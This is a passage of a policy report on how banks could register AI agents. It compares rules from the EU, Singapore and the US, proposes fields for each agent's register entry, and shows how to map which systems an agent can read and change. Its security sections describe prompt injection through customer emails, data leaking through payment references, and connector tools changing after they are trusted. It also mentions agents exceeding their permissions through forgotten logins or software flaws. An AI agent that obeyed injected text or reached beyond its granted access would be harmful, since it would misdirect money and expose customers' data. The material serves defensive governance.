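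The payment repair agent would probably not appear in the database, because correcting business payments is not a high-risk use under the Act. It could easily cause larger financial losses than an agent that assesses small personal loans, but the Act's list reflects the danger to people's rights and safety. A bank's own losses are a matter for its financial supervisors.

The rules for these high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Registration depends on a system counting as high-risk, so in practice banks also have until December 2027 to register their systems.

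### DORA's two lists

DORA has applied to banks and most other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. It is meant to keep them running when their technology fails or is attacked. It requires firms to keep two lists that could include AI agents, though it has no rules specific to agents.

The better-known list, the register of information, covers a firm's contracts with outside suppliers for information and communication technology (ICT) services. Firms must give the full register to their supervisor on request. Supervisors also use the registers to identify suppliers that large parts of the financial system depend on.

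If the bank in the fictional example were in the EU and rented its language model from a cloud company, the register would identify the supplier and the contract. It would show what type of service the bank buys, which business function the service supports, and where the supplier stores and processes data. For important functions, it would also show how easily the bank could replace the supplier and which subcontractors the service relies on. If the supplier had an outage, a supervisor could use banks' registers to find every bank whose payments depended on that supplier.

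The register would be much less useful after the $48,000 fraud. The standard templates offer 19 types of ICT service, none of them specific to AI, so the examiner might see only a contract for cloud software. Firms have to record the sensitivity of the data the supplier stores, but not what an agent can read inside the bank's own systems. The bank could run 50 agents under one contract without adding an entry for each.

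Some agents would not change what the register records. If a bank's own staff build an agent using a model that anyone can download, and run it on the bank's own computers, there may be no ICT service contract to list it under. If a supplier adds an agent to software the bank already uses, the contract is already in the register, and the bank may see no reason to change the entry.

DORA's other list, the inventory that banks must keep of their ICT assets, has received less attention in the debate about AI but is more promising for recording agents. DORA defines an ICT asset as any software or hardware in the systems banks use. An agent is software, so it should count, although DORA does not say so explicitly. The detailed rules require a bank to record each asset's unique identifier and owner, the business functions it supports, whether it is exposed to outside networks, and the links and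 dependencies between assets. Some smaller firms follow simpler rules.

The repair agent's asset record should therefore connect it to the payment queue and the customer records. Of the binding rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring a list of the systems a payment agent can reach. But a link in an asset inventory may mean only that two systems exchange data. The bank doesn't have to record whether the agent can read the payment queue, correct an entry in it or release the money. The bank could also list the platform its agents run on as a single asset, which raises the same problem ASIFMA identified in Singapore.

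### Writable systems and spending limits

As far as the legal texts and the summaries of Singapore's guidelines show, no regime discussed here requires a bank to record either which systems each agent can change or the maximum value of an action it can take without approval. The AI Act's technical documentation and DORA's asset inventory come closest to a list of those systems, but neither law contains anything close to a requirement to record the maximum value.

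FINRA already suggests that firms monitor agents' access and restrict their actions, and under the OCC's November framework an inventory may link an agent to its permitted systems and actions. Neither requires the bank or broker to record this information in one place. A bank could comply with every rule in this section and still have no central record that the repair agent could release $10,000 at a time.

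This is most likely to change soon in Singapore, because MAS already expects an inventory and is about to ask what else the inventory should include about agents. Until then, banks that record which systems an agent can write to and the maximum values allowed do so mostly for themselves and their auditors.

| Regime | Who it covers | Status and date | What it requires or suggests a bank record |
|---|---|---|---|
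| Singapore's AI guidelines | All financial institutions in Singapore | Supervisory expectations; phased in from October 2027 and by October 2028 | Inventory of AI use cases, systems or models, with "key attributes" (draft wording) |
| Financial Stability Board's practices | All types of financial institution | Voluntary; consultation draft of June 2026 | No inventory among the 12 practices as summarised |
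| FINRA's 2026 report | US brokerage firms | Advice; December 2025 | No set list; suggests monitoring agents' access and tracking their actions |
| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | US financial institutions | Voluntary; February 2026 | AI inventory, following NIST |
| EU AI Act database | Mainly providers of high-risk AI | Binding; high-risk rules from December 2027 | Provider, purpose, data used, how the system operates, status |
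| DORA register of information | Most EU financial firms | Binding; since January 2025 | ICT suppliers, contracts, functions supported, location of data |
| DORA asset inventory | Most EU financial firms, with simpler rules for some | Binding; since January 2025 | Software and hardware, owners, functions supported, links between assets |

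## What should each entry in the register contain?

A useful entry needs about 17 fields. In the EU, DORA already requires banks to record some of these facts about their software and suppliers in general, and published proposals cover nearly all the rest. But none of the proposals clearly includes separate lists of the systems the agent can read and those it can change. An examiner looking into the $48,000 fraud would need that distinction straight away.

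### Lists to start from

The most official attempt comes from MindForge, an industry project led by MAS. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and others developed the MindForge toolkit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The members named in Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge* include BlackRock and State Street, but also Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, which sell AI to banks.

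The project's November 2025 executive handbook sets out 17 considerations for managing AI. One is the ability to keep an inventory of "core information on AI use cases", according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. In March 2026, MAS released a longer handbook with practical guidance on building the inventory. Its four sections match MAS's draft guidelines, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

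Neither law firm lists the handbook's inventory fields. The closest list, in Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, is for the draft guidelines and covers purpose, scope, model type, data used, dependencies, life-cycle status, risk rating, validation status, roles and links to documents. Like the 2011 American list for model inventories, it would suit a credit scoring model but has no field for what an agent can change.

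MAS's guidance may improve. Rajah & Tann reports that MAS will form a workgroup to develop frameworks for managing the risks of newer technologies, including agentic AI. The handbook will also change periodically to reflect MAS's expectations, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).

Lists written with agents in mind include more items. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices*, which is not specific to banks, includes an agent's instructions, tools, permissions and types of action, as well as the systems it accesses. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, which the Dubai company sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, adds limits on value, the points at which a person must approve, and who controls the emergency stop.

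JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, also from July, describes the controls the bank is building for agents. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, by de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) of Santander's AI lab, proposes a registry of agents as part of a wider design called ARIA.

### The fields and where they come from

In the table below, "required" means required by DORA. A bank outside the EU can treat those fields as recommended. "Inferred" marks a field based on what an examiner needs to know rather than on a clear requirement in a rule or proposal.

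| Field | Question it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which agent is this, in the register and in the logs? | Required (DORA asset inventory) |
| Accountable owner | Who answers for what it does? | Required (DORA asset inventory) |
| Purpose | What is it for, and what is it not for? | Required in part (DORA: business functions supported) |
| Pilot or live status | Is it on trial or in normal use? | Recommended (MAS draft, IF4IT) |
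| Model and version | Which model picks its steps? | Recommended (Certavixx Technologies) |
| Instructions and configuration | What has the bank told it to do? | Recommended (IF4IT) |
| Vendor | Which outside company can change it or switch it off? | Required for contracted services (DORA register of information) |
| Tools | What requests can it make? | Recommended (IF4IT, Certavixx Technologies) |
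| Readable systems | What can it see? | Links between systems required (DORA); separate list inferred |
| Writable systems | What can it change or set off? | Links between systems required (DORA); separate list inferred |
| Action limits | How much can it do alone? | Recommended (Certavixx Technologies) |
| Approver | Who decides when it reaches a limit? | Approval points recommended (Certavixx Technologies); naming the approver inferred |
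| Means of shutdown | How does the bank stop it, and who can? | Recommended (Certavixx Technologies, JPMorgan Chase) |
| Location of logs | Where is the record of what it did? | Inferred |
| Dependence on other agents | What else fails or changes if it does? | Links required (DORA); recommended for agents (de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues) |
| Last review | When did somebody last check this entry? | Recommended (Certavixx Technologies) |
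| Retirement date | When did it stop, or when must it stop? | Inferred |

The identifier is useful only if it also appears in the logs. JPMorgan Chase wants firms to be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software, which is impossible if the agent uses an employee's login. Singapore's general framework for agentic AI, as restated by the software company LatticeFlow AI, ties each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a user or a department. MAS is also developing a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate, according to *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026).

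The owner should be a named person. BNY assigns employee numbers to its digital employees, which is a sensible way to identify them, but an agent can't be disciplined or called to meet an examiner. JPMorgan Chase advises firms not to think of agents as "synthetic employees" and wants accountability to stay with identifiable people.

A pilot's entry needs the same fields as a live agent's if the pilot touches real data or real money. A bank may call an agent a pilot for a year while the agent works on customers' payments every day, so the entry should give the date when the bank will either end the pilot or extend it.

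A version number and a link to the stored text are enough to record the agent's instructions. The full text may run to many pages, and publishing it across the bank would help anyone who wanted to trick the agent.

Each entry should list both the agent's tools and the systems it can write to. The two lists overlap, but one tool can reach several systems, and one system can allow very different actions. For example, an agent with write access to the payment queue might only be able to correct a misspelt street name, or it might be able to send $10,000 to a stranger.

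Retired agents should stay in the register, with their retirement dates. A customer may complain about a payment months after the bank has switched the agent off, and a forgotten login can remain after the agent is retired. LatticeFlow AI lists removing unused identities among its controls, and the bank can use the retirement date as the deadline for doing so.

### The payment repair agent's entry

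The entry below shows the fictional repair agent as it stood on the morning of the fraud.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PAY-0147 |
| Accountable owner | M. Keller, head of payment operations |
| Purpose | Correct and release rejected business payments; not for personal customers |
| Pilot or live status | Live since 2 March 2026, after a four-month pilot |
| Model and version | Rented language model, version 4.1 |
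| Instructions and configuration | Version 12, of 8 September 2026 (link to text) |
| Vendor | Cloud company for the model; the bank built the rest |
| Tools | Search customer records; search emails; open, correct and release a queued payment; look up a sanctions result; add a case note |
| Readable systems | Customer records, customer emails, payment queue, sanctions screening results |
| Writable systems | Payment queue (correct details, release payment); case notes (add only) |
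| Action limits | $10,000 per payment; no limit per invoice, recipient or day |
| Approver | Duty payments supervisor, above $10,000 |
| Means of shutdown | Payments control desk disables the agent's login; last tested 14 July 2026 |
| Location of logs | Tool calls in the central log store; approvals in the payment system |
| Dependence on other agents | Takes no work from other agents; shares its model with the customer email agent |
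| Last review | 8 September 2026, after new instructions |
| Retirement date | None set; next review by 8 March 2027 |

Even a fully accurate version of this entry would not prevent the fraud, but anyone who read it beforehand could see that the agent reads emails from outsiders, can release money, and has no limit on the total it pays towards one invoice.

The entry is accurate only if the bank knows which systems the agent can actually reach. A bank that copied the list from the agent's design document could easily miss some.

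### What counts as one agent?

Certavixx Technologies argues that banks should count the whole system through which a model acts, including its instructions, memory, tools, permissions and human approvers. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade group, instead asked the Financial Stability Board to distinguish between use cases, systems and features, which are capabilities inside a broader product (GFMA, 2026). MAS's draft also distinguishes use cases from systems.

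Those distinctions help, but they don't tell a bank how many entries to write. A workable rule is:

*Agents share an entry only if they have the same owner, purpose, permissions and action limits. A temporary helper belongs in the entry of the agent that started it, provided the helper can do nothing that agent cannot.*

If the bank runs 40 copies of the repair agent, they share one entry, which should give the number of copies. Any daily limit has to apply to all 40 together, because 40 copies that may each release $100,000 a day can release $4 million in total. Each copy also needs its own number in the logs. If another team gets copies with a limit of $25,000 per payment, those need a second entry, even though the software is identical.

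Suppose the repair agent starts a helper to search old emails for an account number. The helper needs no entry because it uses the agent's own access and stops when the search ends, but the agent's entry should record that the agent can start helpers. The helper needs its own entry if it can also query a credit bureau and the repair agent can't. It also needs one if it keeps running and serves several agents, because it then has a purpose of its own.

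A vendor product is harder to register because the agent may be one feature among hundreds. Under the rule, the bank writes an entry when it switches the feature on, and a product with one agent for payment queries and another for refunds gets two entries. The bank may not be able to fill in every field because, as GFMA points out, suppliers know far more about their AI than the banks that use it. In those fields, the entry should say "not disclosed by supplier", since a blank could mean either that nobody knows or that nobody asked. Under MAS's final guidelines, as CNA reported, the institution is accountable whether or not the supplier discloses the information.

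The rule works least well for assistants that employees configure themselves. At BNY, where more than half of the staff are building agents, strict counting could produce tens of thousands of entries. Most of these assistants probably draft text and look things up. They can share an entry if the same team owns them, they serve the same general purpose, and the same rule sets their access, such as "reads whatever its user can read". However, the shared entry then no longer lists actual systems.

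A single entry for "staff assistants" leaves out too much once an assistant can change anything outside its user's own documents. A payments clerk's assistant might inherit the clerk's power to release money, and an examiner couldn't tell that from the entry. An assistant with that kind of write access should therefore get its own entry, as should one that its maker shares with colleagues for a specific job. Some employees will have to register something they regard as a personal shortcut, and many won't think to do it. GFMA observes that tools which need little or no programming are spreading AI development across firms and making oversight and documentation harder.

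The rule also makes the label irrelevant, because a name doesn't change what the software can do. Certavixx Technologies warns that a bank could avoid controls by calling an agent a "workflow tool" or "copilot", or could fill its inventory with chat assistants by calling everything an agent.

### When must an entry change?

The bank should update an entry before any of these changes takes effect:

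- a new tool, or access to another system through an existing tool
- permission to change something the agent could previously only read
- a higher action limit, or a looser rule on approval
- a new model version, supplier or set of instructions
- a new purpose or type of customer
- a new owner or approver, or a move from pilot to live use
- a new dependence on another agent

Certavixx Technologies proposes most of these as reasons to reassess whether an agent is safe, which is separate from updating the register. For example, a new owner changes the entry but doesn't require new tests, whereas a new model version may need a lot of testing even though it changes only one field. The company accepts that a small change may need only a targeted review.

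If a bank updates its register by surveying every department once a year, it will record each change about six months late on average, assuming changes happen evenly through the year. A bank with 100 agents that each change four times a year would make 400 changes between surveys. If somebody raised the repair agent's limit from $10,000 to $100,000 in February, a register compiled in January would show the old limit for the next eleven months, and the staff who relied on it would have no reason to doubt it. Departments would also waste time reporting on agents that hadn't changed.

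Connecting the register to the process that makes the change is more reliable. The access team would not grant a new permission until the owner had updated the entry, and the payment system would accept a higher limit only with a reference to the register. The survey could then serve as a check on that process.

Suppliers can replace a model without asking the bank, which can leave the register out of date. Certavixx Technologies wants banks' contracts to require advance notice of material changes. GFMA also wants suppliers to disclose such changes promptly, but warns that banks may lack the bargaining power to insist. If the supplier's system reports a model version with each response, a bank without a contractual right to notice should at least record that version and compare it with the register.

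The register should also keep old versions of each entry. An examiner investigating a fraud needs to know what the agent was allowed to do on the day it happened, and the bank will probably have changed the limits since then.

### What can entries for single agents not show?

Even a perfect set of entries describes agents one at a time. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that each agent can pass its own checks while the group produces a result the bank would never have approved. Their minimum version of ARIA has nine elements:

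1. a registry with each agent's identity, version, owner, purpose, model history and place of use
2. a matrix of permitted actions by agent, workflow, tool, type of data and jurisdiction
3. a map of how agents depend on one another, including shared models, tools and data
4. operating rules for each workflow, with thresholds for escalating problems in the combined outcome
5. monitoring of outcomes across all the agents, for fairness and conduct
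6. logs of tool calls, delegated decisions, shared data and approaches to a limit
7. a graduated response to warning signs, from closer monitoring to shutdown
8. a process that turns incidents and near misses into changed rules
9. regular exercises that keep human reviewers competent

The entry described in this section covers the registry, much of the matrix and, through its dependence field, a small part of the map. The other six elements concern how the bank runs its agents, so they belong outside the register.

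To illustrate the problem, the researchers simulated 200 automated components that approve or decline loans. The applicants came from two equally creditworthy groups, but one group had thin credit files, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness were less certain. Each component lowered an applicant's score according to that uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − (caution × uncertainty)

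Two applicants, one from each group, might both have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.5. At the simulation's average starting caution of 0.3, the applicant with a full file (uncertainty 0.30) scores 0.41, and the one with a thin file (uncertainty 0.65) scores 0.305. A component that approves scores above 0.4 would accept the first and decline the second. It would still pass its own check, which tested only whether applicants with the same score got the same decision.

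The components also responded to a shared signal about loan portfolio losses, which made them all more cautious over time. The gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, even though no component ever failed its check. When the researchers monitored the combined outcome and cut the authority of the most cautious components, the gap stayed at about 5 points. That remedy was idealised because it assumed the gap could be measured directly and without delay. The researchers don't claim that the figures estimate real lending or that Santander uses the design.

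The simulation is weaker evidence than it first appears that the components' collective behaviour matters. Comparing any single component's approval rates for the two groups would have revealed the bias, so much of the failure comes from a weak check. The collective part of the failure comes from the shared signal, which pushed all 200 components in the same direction. A register with 200 accurate entries would reveal this only if the dependence field named the signal, and a reviewer could then find all 200 components with one search.

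Combinations of permissions are a more direct problem for a register. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also describe valid permissions that add up to a chain of actions nobody authorised. For example, another agent might update account details in customer records at a customer's request, and the repair agent then reads those records and releases payments. Together the two agents can change the details and send the money, which neither could do alone, but each entry would look reasonable to the person reviewing it.

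If every entry uses the same names for the same systems, a bank can catch some of these chains with a simple search for systems that one agent writes to and another reads. The search would find the customer records in this example, but it would miss agents that influence each other through something the register doesn't list, such as a shared inbox.

### Should any of the fields be compulsory?

The industry mainly worries that examples will become requirements. The Financial Stability Board's draft mentions keeping AI inventories in dedicated tools and includes a case study on documenting uses of AI. GFMA asked the Board to present both as illustrations and to let firms choose the scope and detail of their inventories. It argues that rigid expectations about particular technologies would quickly become obsolete, that low-risk uses shouldn't need the same paperwork as high-risk ones, and that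 global banks already struggle with definitions that differ between countries.

JPMorgan Chase similarly opposes a uniform set of controls for all agents, because agents differ in their autonomy, their connections and the harm they can do. It notes that many practices for governing agents are still new and that some depend on information only suppliers have. It prefers guidance with example practices to fixed technical requirements.

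A compulsory field for the exact model version would be empty for many vendor products, and a detailed template written in 2026 could look outdated by 2028. Banks would also fill in long forms badly.

Certavixx Technologies replies that a voluntary menu lets a bank treat strength in one area as making up for weakness in another. It wants regulators to specify minimum inventory fields, including permissions and human controls, and to name some failings that nothing can offset, such as unrestricted access to customers' money or an untested emergency stop. Certavixx has an obvious interest in such rules because it proposes its own assurance framework, but its point about trade-offs is sound. Excellent documentation of the repair agent's accuracy would not have made up for the lack of a limit on each invoice.

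JPMorgan Chase supports giving each agent an identifier, a named owner, defined authority and boundaries for escalation, along with the ability to halt it. It wants records good enough to reconstruct who authorised important actions and within what scope. It also wants monitoring to detect when an agent uses resources outside its authority, which requires the bank to have written down what that authority is.

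Requiring banks to fill in a field is also much less demanding than requiring them to adopt a control. If a supervisor required banks to record action limits, a bank could still write "none" and defend that choice. GFMA's request for flexibility over scope is harder to accept. If each bank decides which agents to list, an examiner can't tell whether a bank with a short register has few agents or defines them narrowly.

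A reasonable minimum would be seven fields for every agent that can change a bank's systems: identifier, owner, readable systems, writable systems, action limits, means of shutdown and location of logs. These describe the agent's authority and the people responsible for it, so they should go out of date more slowly than fields about its technology. The remaining ten fields could vary with risk, and agents with no write access could have shorter entries. A bank that already knew the answers could fill in the seven fields in minutes, but many banks would first have to find out which systems each agent can read and write to.

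## How can a bank establish which systems an agent can read and change?

A bank has to establish what an agent can read and change from its live systems, because the agent's design document usually lists only the systems its builders meant it to use. The bank starts with every login and connection the agent has, then follows the automatic links between systems, since a change in one often causes a change in another. This shows the agent's effective access, which is everything it can reach directly or through other systems. The payment repair agent's register entry lists two writable systems, but the agent can change six.

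### How agents get access

The tidiest way to establish what an agent can read and change is to give it a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. The bank can see what the account may do and can switch it off without locking out an employee. But the account may allow much more than the agent's job requires. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a live system of agents that checks the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The institution had no process for fitting a login to a single agent's task, so the agents used production accounts with far broader permissions than any task needed. Access reviews then found permissions that nobody could justify. The paper covers one deployment and doesn't count the excess permissions, but the problem is probably common, since reusing a broad account is quicker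 than designing a narrow one.

An agent can also act with an employee's permissions. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, people commonly give agents their own logins. A bank's documents might describe a payments clerk's agent as a tool for drafting replies, but with the clerk's login it can do whatever the clerk can, including using any access left over from a previous job. The gap between documented and actual access is widest for agents that operate a computer through its screen and browser. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), general guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that such an agent can take any action a person could take there, without a specially built tool.

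The Singapore framework's rule of thumb is that employees should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This limit is sensible but far too high for most agents. A clerk may need a dozen systems in a week, while the clerk's agent needs only two of them for one task.

If a supplier runs the agent, the bank may give the supplier a key, a long code that the agent sends when it contacts the bank's systems. NIST warns that a fixed key doesn't prove who is using it and typically gives access to everything behind the connection. Even if the bank's documents name one agent, the supplier's other software or a thief could use the same key. IMDA advises organisations to ask suppliers for logs of tool calls, a separate identity for each agent and keys with restricted scope. If the supplier can't provide these, the organisation should consider another product or keep sensitive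 data away from the agent.

Connectors are the hardest route to document. Many agents now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to find and use outside tools and data. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), explains that MCP relies on OAuth, an existing standard, to authorise access. Under OAuth, the agent presents a token, a digital pass that can specify what its holder may do.

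The token controls what the agent may ask of the connector, but the connector may use its own login to the database behind it, and that login may allow more. A tool called "look up customer" could run on a login that can also edit customers. The available tools can also change, because the agent gets its list of tools from the connector. If the connector's operator adds "update customer", the agent may gain write access without anyone at the bank changing the agent. Guda and colleagues cite research on a malicious version of this, in which a tool's behaviour changes after an organisation has begun to trust it.

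### Following a change from system to system

A bank can use an agent's logins and connectors to list the systems the agent can change directly. To find those it can change indirectly, the bank can draw a graph with a point for each system. An arrow runs from one system to another if a change in the first can automatically cause a change in the second.

The calculation has three steps:

1. List the systems the agent can change directly.
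2. Add every system that an arrow reaches from a system already on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing new.

In symbols, let W₀ be the first list and T(W) the set of systems that changes in W can trigger. Then:

Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ ∪ T(Wₙ)

The bank stops when a round adds no new systems, so that Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ. This always happens eventually, because the bank has a finite number of systems and every earlier round adds at least one.

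The payment repair agent can write to the payment queue and add case notes. Permission to add notes could also let it change customer records, although it looks like the more harmless of the two permissions. Suppose that, years ago, the bank's programmers wrote a script to save call centre staff from typing each new address twice. The script copies the address from any case note headed "address confirmed" into the customer records, without checking who wrote the note.

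| Round | Systems added | How the agent reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Payment queue, case notes | Its own permissions |
| 1 | Account ledger, payment network | Releasing a payment debits the customer's account and sends an instruction to another bank |
| 1 | Customer records | A note headed "address confirmed" sets off the script |
| 2 | Card system | It copies new addresses overnight and posts replacement cards to them |
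| 3 | None | |

The agent can change a company's address in the customer records, and so redirect its replacement cards, but its register entry lists those records only as a system it can read. Nobody gave the agent permission to make this change, and a review of its login would not reveal that it can. The register should list the customer records as writable, with a comment such as "address only, through case notes". It would be better still for the bank to make the script ignore notes written by agents. Rerunning the calculation would then leave four systems.

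A graph of whole systems can exaggerate an agent's reach. The script only changes addresses, so the repair agent can't use it to raise a customer's credit limit. If each point is an action, such as "change address in customer records", the graph is larger but much more accurate. A bank with 200 systems and ten actions in each would have 2,000 points, which a computer can search almost instantly. Finding the arrows takes much longer, because many are in old scripts that only a few people remember.

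Some arrows depend on a person's approval. If a clerk has to approve each address change, the agent can propose one but not complete it. The bank should run the calculation with and without those arrows, since a clerk who approves everything provides little protection.

Parts of the graph may already exist. In the EU, a bank can take candidate arrows from the links in its DORA asset inventory. Booth and colleagues are considering Next Generation Access Control, a standard that stores an organisation's access policies as a single graph of users, objects and their attributes. That graph would help with the starting list, but it would not reveal the address script unless somebody had also recorded what the script does.

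An agent's reach can also grow without any change to the agent. A new script connecting the customer records and the loan system would extend what the repair agent can affect, and the script's programmer might not know the agent exists. A bank therefore has to repeat the calculation whenever it changes an agent or the links between systems.

### Checking the graph against reality

The graph can be wrong when the systems differ from their documentation. Suppose a bank tests a new payment agent in an environment that is meant to be isolated but still has a live connection to the payment network. A graph based on the intended setup would show no route to real money, yet the agent could send real payments that the testers would mistake for simulated ones.

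A bank can address this by testing the agent's connections. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA suggests attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work. A tester could use the repair agent's login to try to open a system outside its list, or add a marked case note in a test copy of the bank's systems and see what else changes. The second test would have uncovered the address script if the tester had used the right heading and the copy had included the script.

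Even a well-tested graph shows only the access that the bank's systems are set up to allow. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit a software flaw or find and use a forgotten login. A determined or manipulated agent might therefore reach more than the graph shows.

### Why read access matters

An agent that can only read data can still pose risks. IMDA rates the ability to modify data as riskier than the ability to read it, other things being equal, but it also lists access to sensitive data and exposure to outside systems as separate risks.

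Reading outside text is dangerous because a language model receives both instructions and data as text, and can follow data as if it were an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in an email or document, a technique called prompt injection. The $48,000 fraud didn't require prompt injection, because the agent accepted the false bank details as genuine. Instructions hidden in an email could also tell the agent to do something unrelated to the payment.

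To leak information this way, an agent needs to read text from outsiders, have access to confidential data and have a way to send data out. The repair agent reads customer emails and can look up every business customer. It has no tool for sending email, but it can correct payment details, and a payment usually carries a short reference that the recipient can read. Someone could email the agent a request to put another customer's account number in that reference. The payment amount and the receiving account could both be correct, so a reviewer who checked only those would miss the leak.

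Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of leak. The bank could let the agent see only the records of the customer whose payment it is repairing, or have ordinary software fill in the reference. IMDA prefers controls like these, which make an action impossible, to written instructions telling the agent not to do it. These controls don't prevent misdirected payments, because an agent that reads a false email and can release money can pay the wrong person even if it has no confidential data.

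Filtering what the agent reads also helps. In the credit system that Guda and colleagues describe, the model never sees applicants' raw documents. An earlier step extracts the required fields and strips out some personal information. The researchers say this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because an attacker can put a crafted value in one of the fields.

They also point out that a hidden instruction may cause a lender to break the law even if no data leaks and no money goes missing. US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons when they refuse credit, and if a hidden instruction changes the decision, the reasons in the refusal letter may be wrong.

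Read access can also become write access. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the repair agent can search a mailbox that contains a password, the systems that password unlocks belong in the agent's graph.

The bank can trace the same graph backwards to find which systems and people supply the text the agent reads. IMDA recommends a similar method, called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through an agent's workflows. For example, the customer records that the repair agent reads can contain text from outsiders, even though they look like a trustworthy internal source. The agent writes case notes based on customers' emails, and the address script copies text from those notes into the records. An outsider's false address could therefore enter the bank's official records, where the agent and everyone else would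 later treat it as verified.

### Segregation of duties

Banks divide sensitive jobs so that no one can complete them alone. For example, one employee enters or changes the details of a payment and another releases it. This practice, called segregation of duties, protects against mistakes as well as theft, because the second employee may notice what the first got wrong.

The repair agent breaks this rule because, for payments up to $10,000, it both decides which bank details are correct and releases the money. A clerk who had believed the false email would still have needed a colleague to release the payment.

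Banks have long let ordinary software process payments without a person at each stage. Such software applies fixed rules that people wrote and approved in advance, and the wording of an email can't make it do something else. Letting the repair agent work the same way is harder to justify because it makes a fresh judgement about each case, and segregation of duties exists to check that kind of judgement.

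Giving the two tasks to separate agents is a reasonable start. IMDA notes that an organisation can set each agent's tools and permissions separately when several agents specialise in different tasks. But the separation can fail in several ways:

- One agent changes the records that the other relies on, as with the account-update agent and the repair agent in the previous section.
- A supervising agent can call both, so it can direct the whole transaction even though it has neither permission itself.
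- The second agent checks the first one's work using the same model and the same email, so whatever fooled the first may fool the second.
- Both agents use one service account with both permissions.

An agent that borrows its users' permissions can undermine the separation between their roles. Suppose an assistant works for both a clerk who enters payments and a supervisor who approves them. It never has more authority than the person it is helping, so it satisfies Singapore's rule of thumb. But if it keeps both sets of permissions or carries notes from one job to the other, it could prepare a payment for the clerk and then approve it for the supervisor. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty handling agents that act for several people with different permissions.

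A bank can look for these failures with the graph it already has. It first lists pairs of actions that nobody should control alone, such as changing a payee's bank details and releasing a payment. It then checks whether any agent's effective access includes both actions in a pair. It repeats the check for linked agents, combining their access whenever one can call the other or write something the other reads.

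This will produce false alarms, because two agents can share a system without being able to complete a harmful transaction, so a person has to review each match. For low-value payments, the bank may reasonably accept the risk, but it should do so knowingly and record the decision.

### Work on agent identity

All of this is easier if the bank can tell which agent did what. If the repair agent shares a login with three employees, the bank can't tell whose access it is mapping. Several public bodies are therefore working on identities for agents, but none has finished.

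The Singapore framework (current version May 2026) is the most concrete. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation should issue and track all agents' identities and permissions centrally, and record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular person. Permissions should be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and not be transferable to another agent.

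The framework also describes where current technology falls short. Existing systems typically grant fixed permissions, but an agent's needs can change with the task and the risk. Most also tend to be designed for one individual per login, which makes it hard to keep track when an agent starts several helpers. Banks that want to follow the advice may therefore have to build some of the controls themselves.

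In the United States, NIST is planning a project on agent identity, and its February concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. That question is central for banks and has no settled answer. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an identity standards group, told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from access systems that are still maturing. Respondents to a separate NIST request broadly agreed that its existing digital identity guidelines are a foundation but incomplete for agents, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

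NIST has made some progress since then. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which address part of the problem with stolen credentials. It also published blog posts on agent identity in August and October. But the project is still collecting comments, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* from NCCoE, the NIST cybersecurity centre that runs it. The centre plans to eventually publish a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products.

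NIST's project initially covers agents inside an organisation and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. On 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced that MAS would develop a Know Your Agent protocol for external agents (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). When a customer's agent contacts a bank, the protocol will provide information on the agent's identity, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, and its origins and reliability. The bank can then decide what to let the agent do and give it a dedicated secure channel.

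Chia advised consumers not to give agents their financial logins, partly because a bank can't tell whether an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is following its instructions. He also asked who should be responsible if the agent doesn't follow them. Better information about an agent's mandate would help answer that question but would not be enough to settle it.

Know Your Agent could affect the graphs of a bank's own agents, even though it will not show what those agents can change, because a customer's agent may soon send requests that one of the bank's agents reads and acts on. The bank would then need to treat the customer's agent as a source of outside text, however well it had verified that agent's identity.

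### What an identity proves

A well-designed agent identity shows that a request came from whoever holds a particular credential, and that the bank issued that credential to a particular agent. It can also link the agent to the person or department it acts for. The bank can then distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's and withdraw one agent's access without affecting other agents.

The strength of the proof depends on the credential. NIST explains that anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it. Newer methods also require senders to prove that they hold a secret key, which makes a stolen token much less useful.

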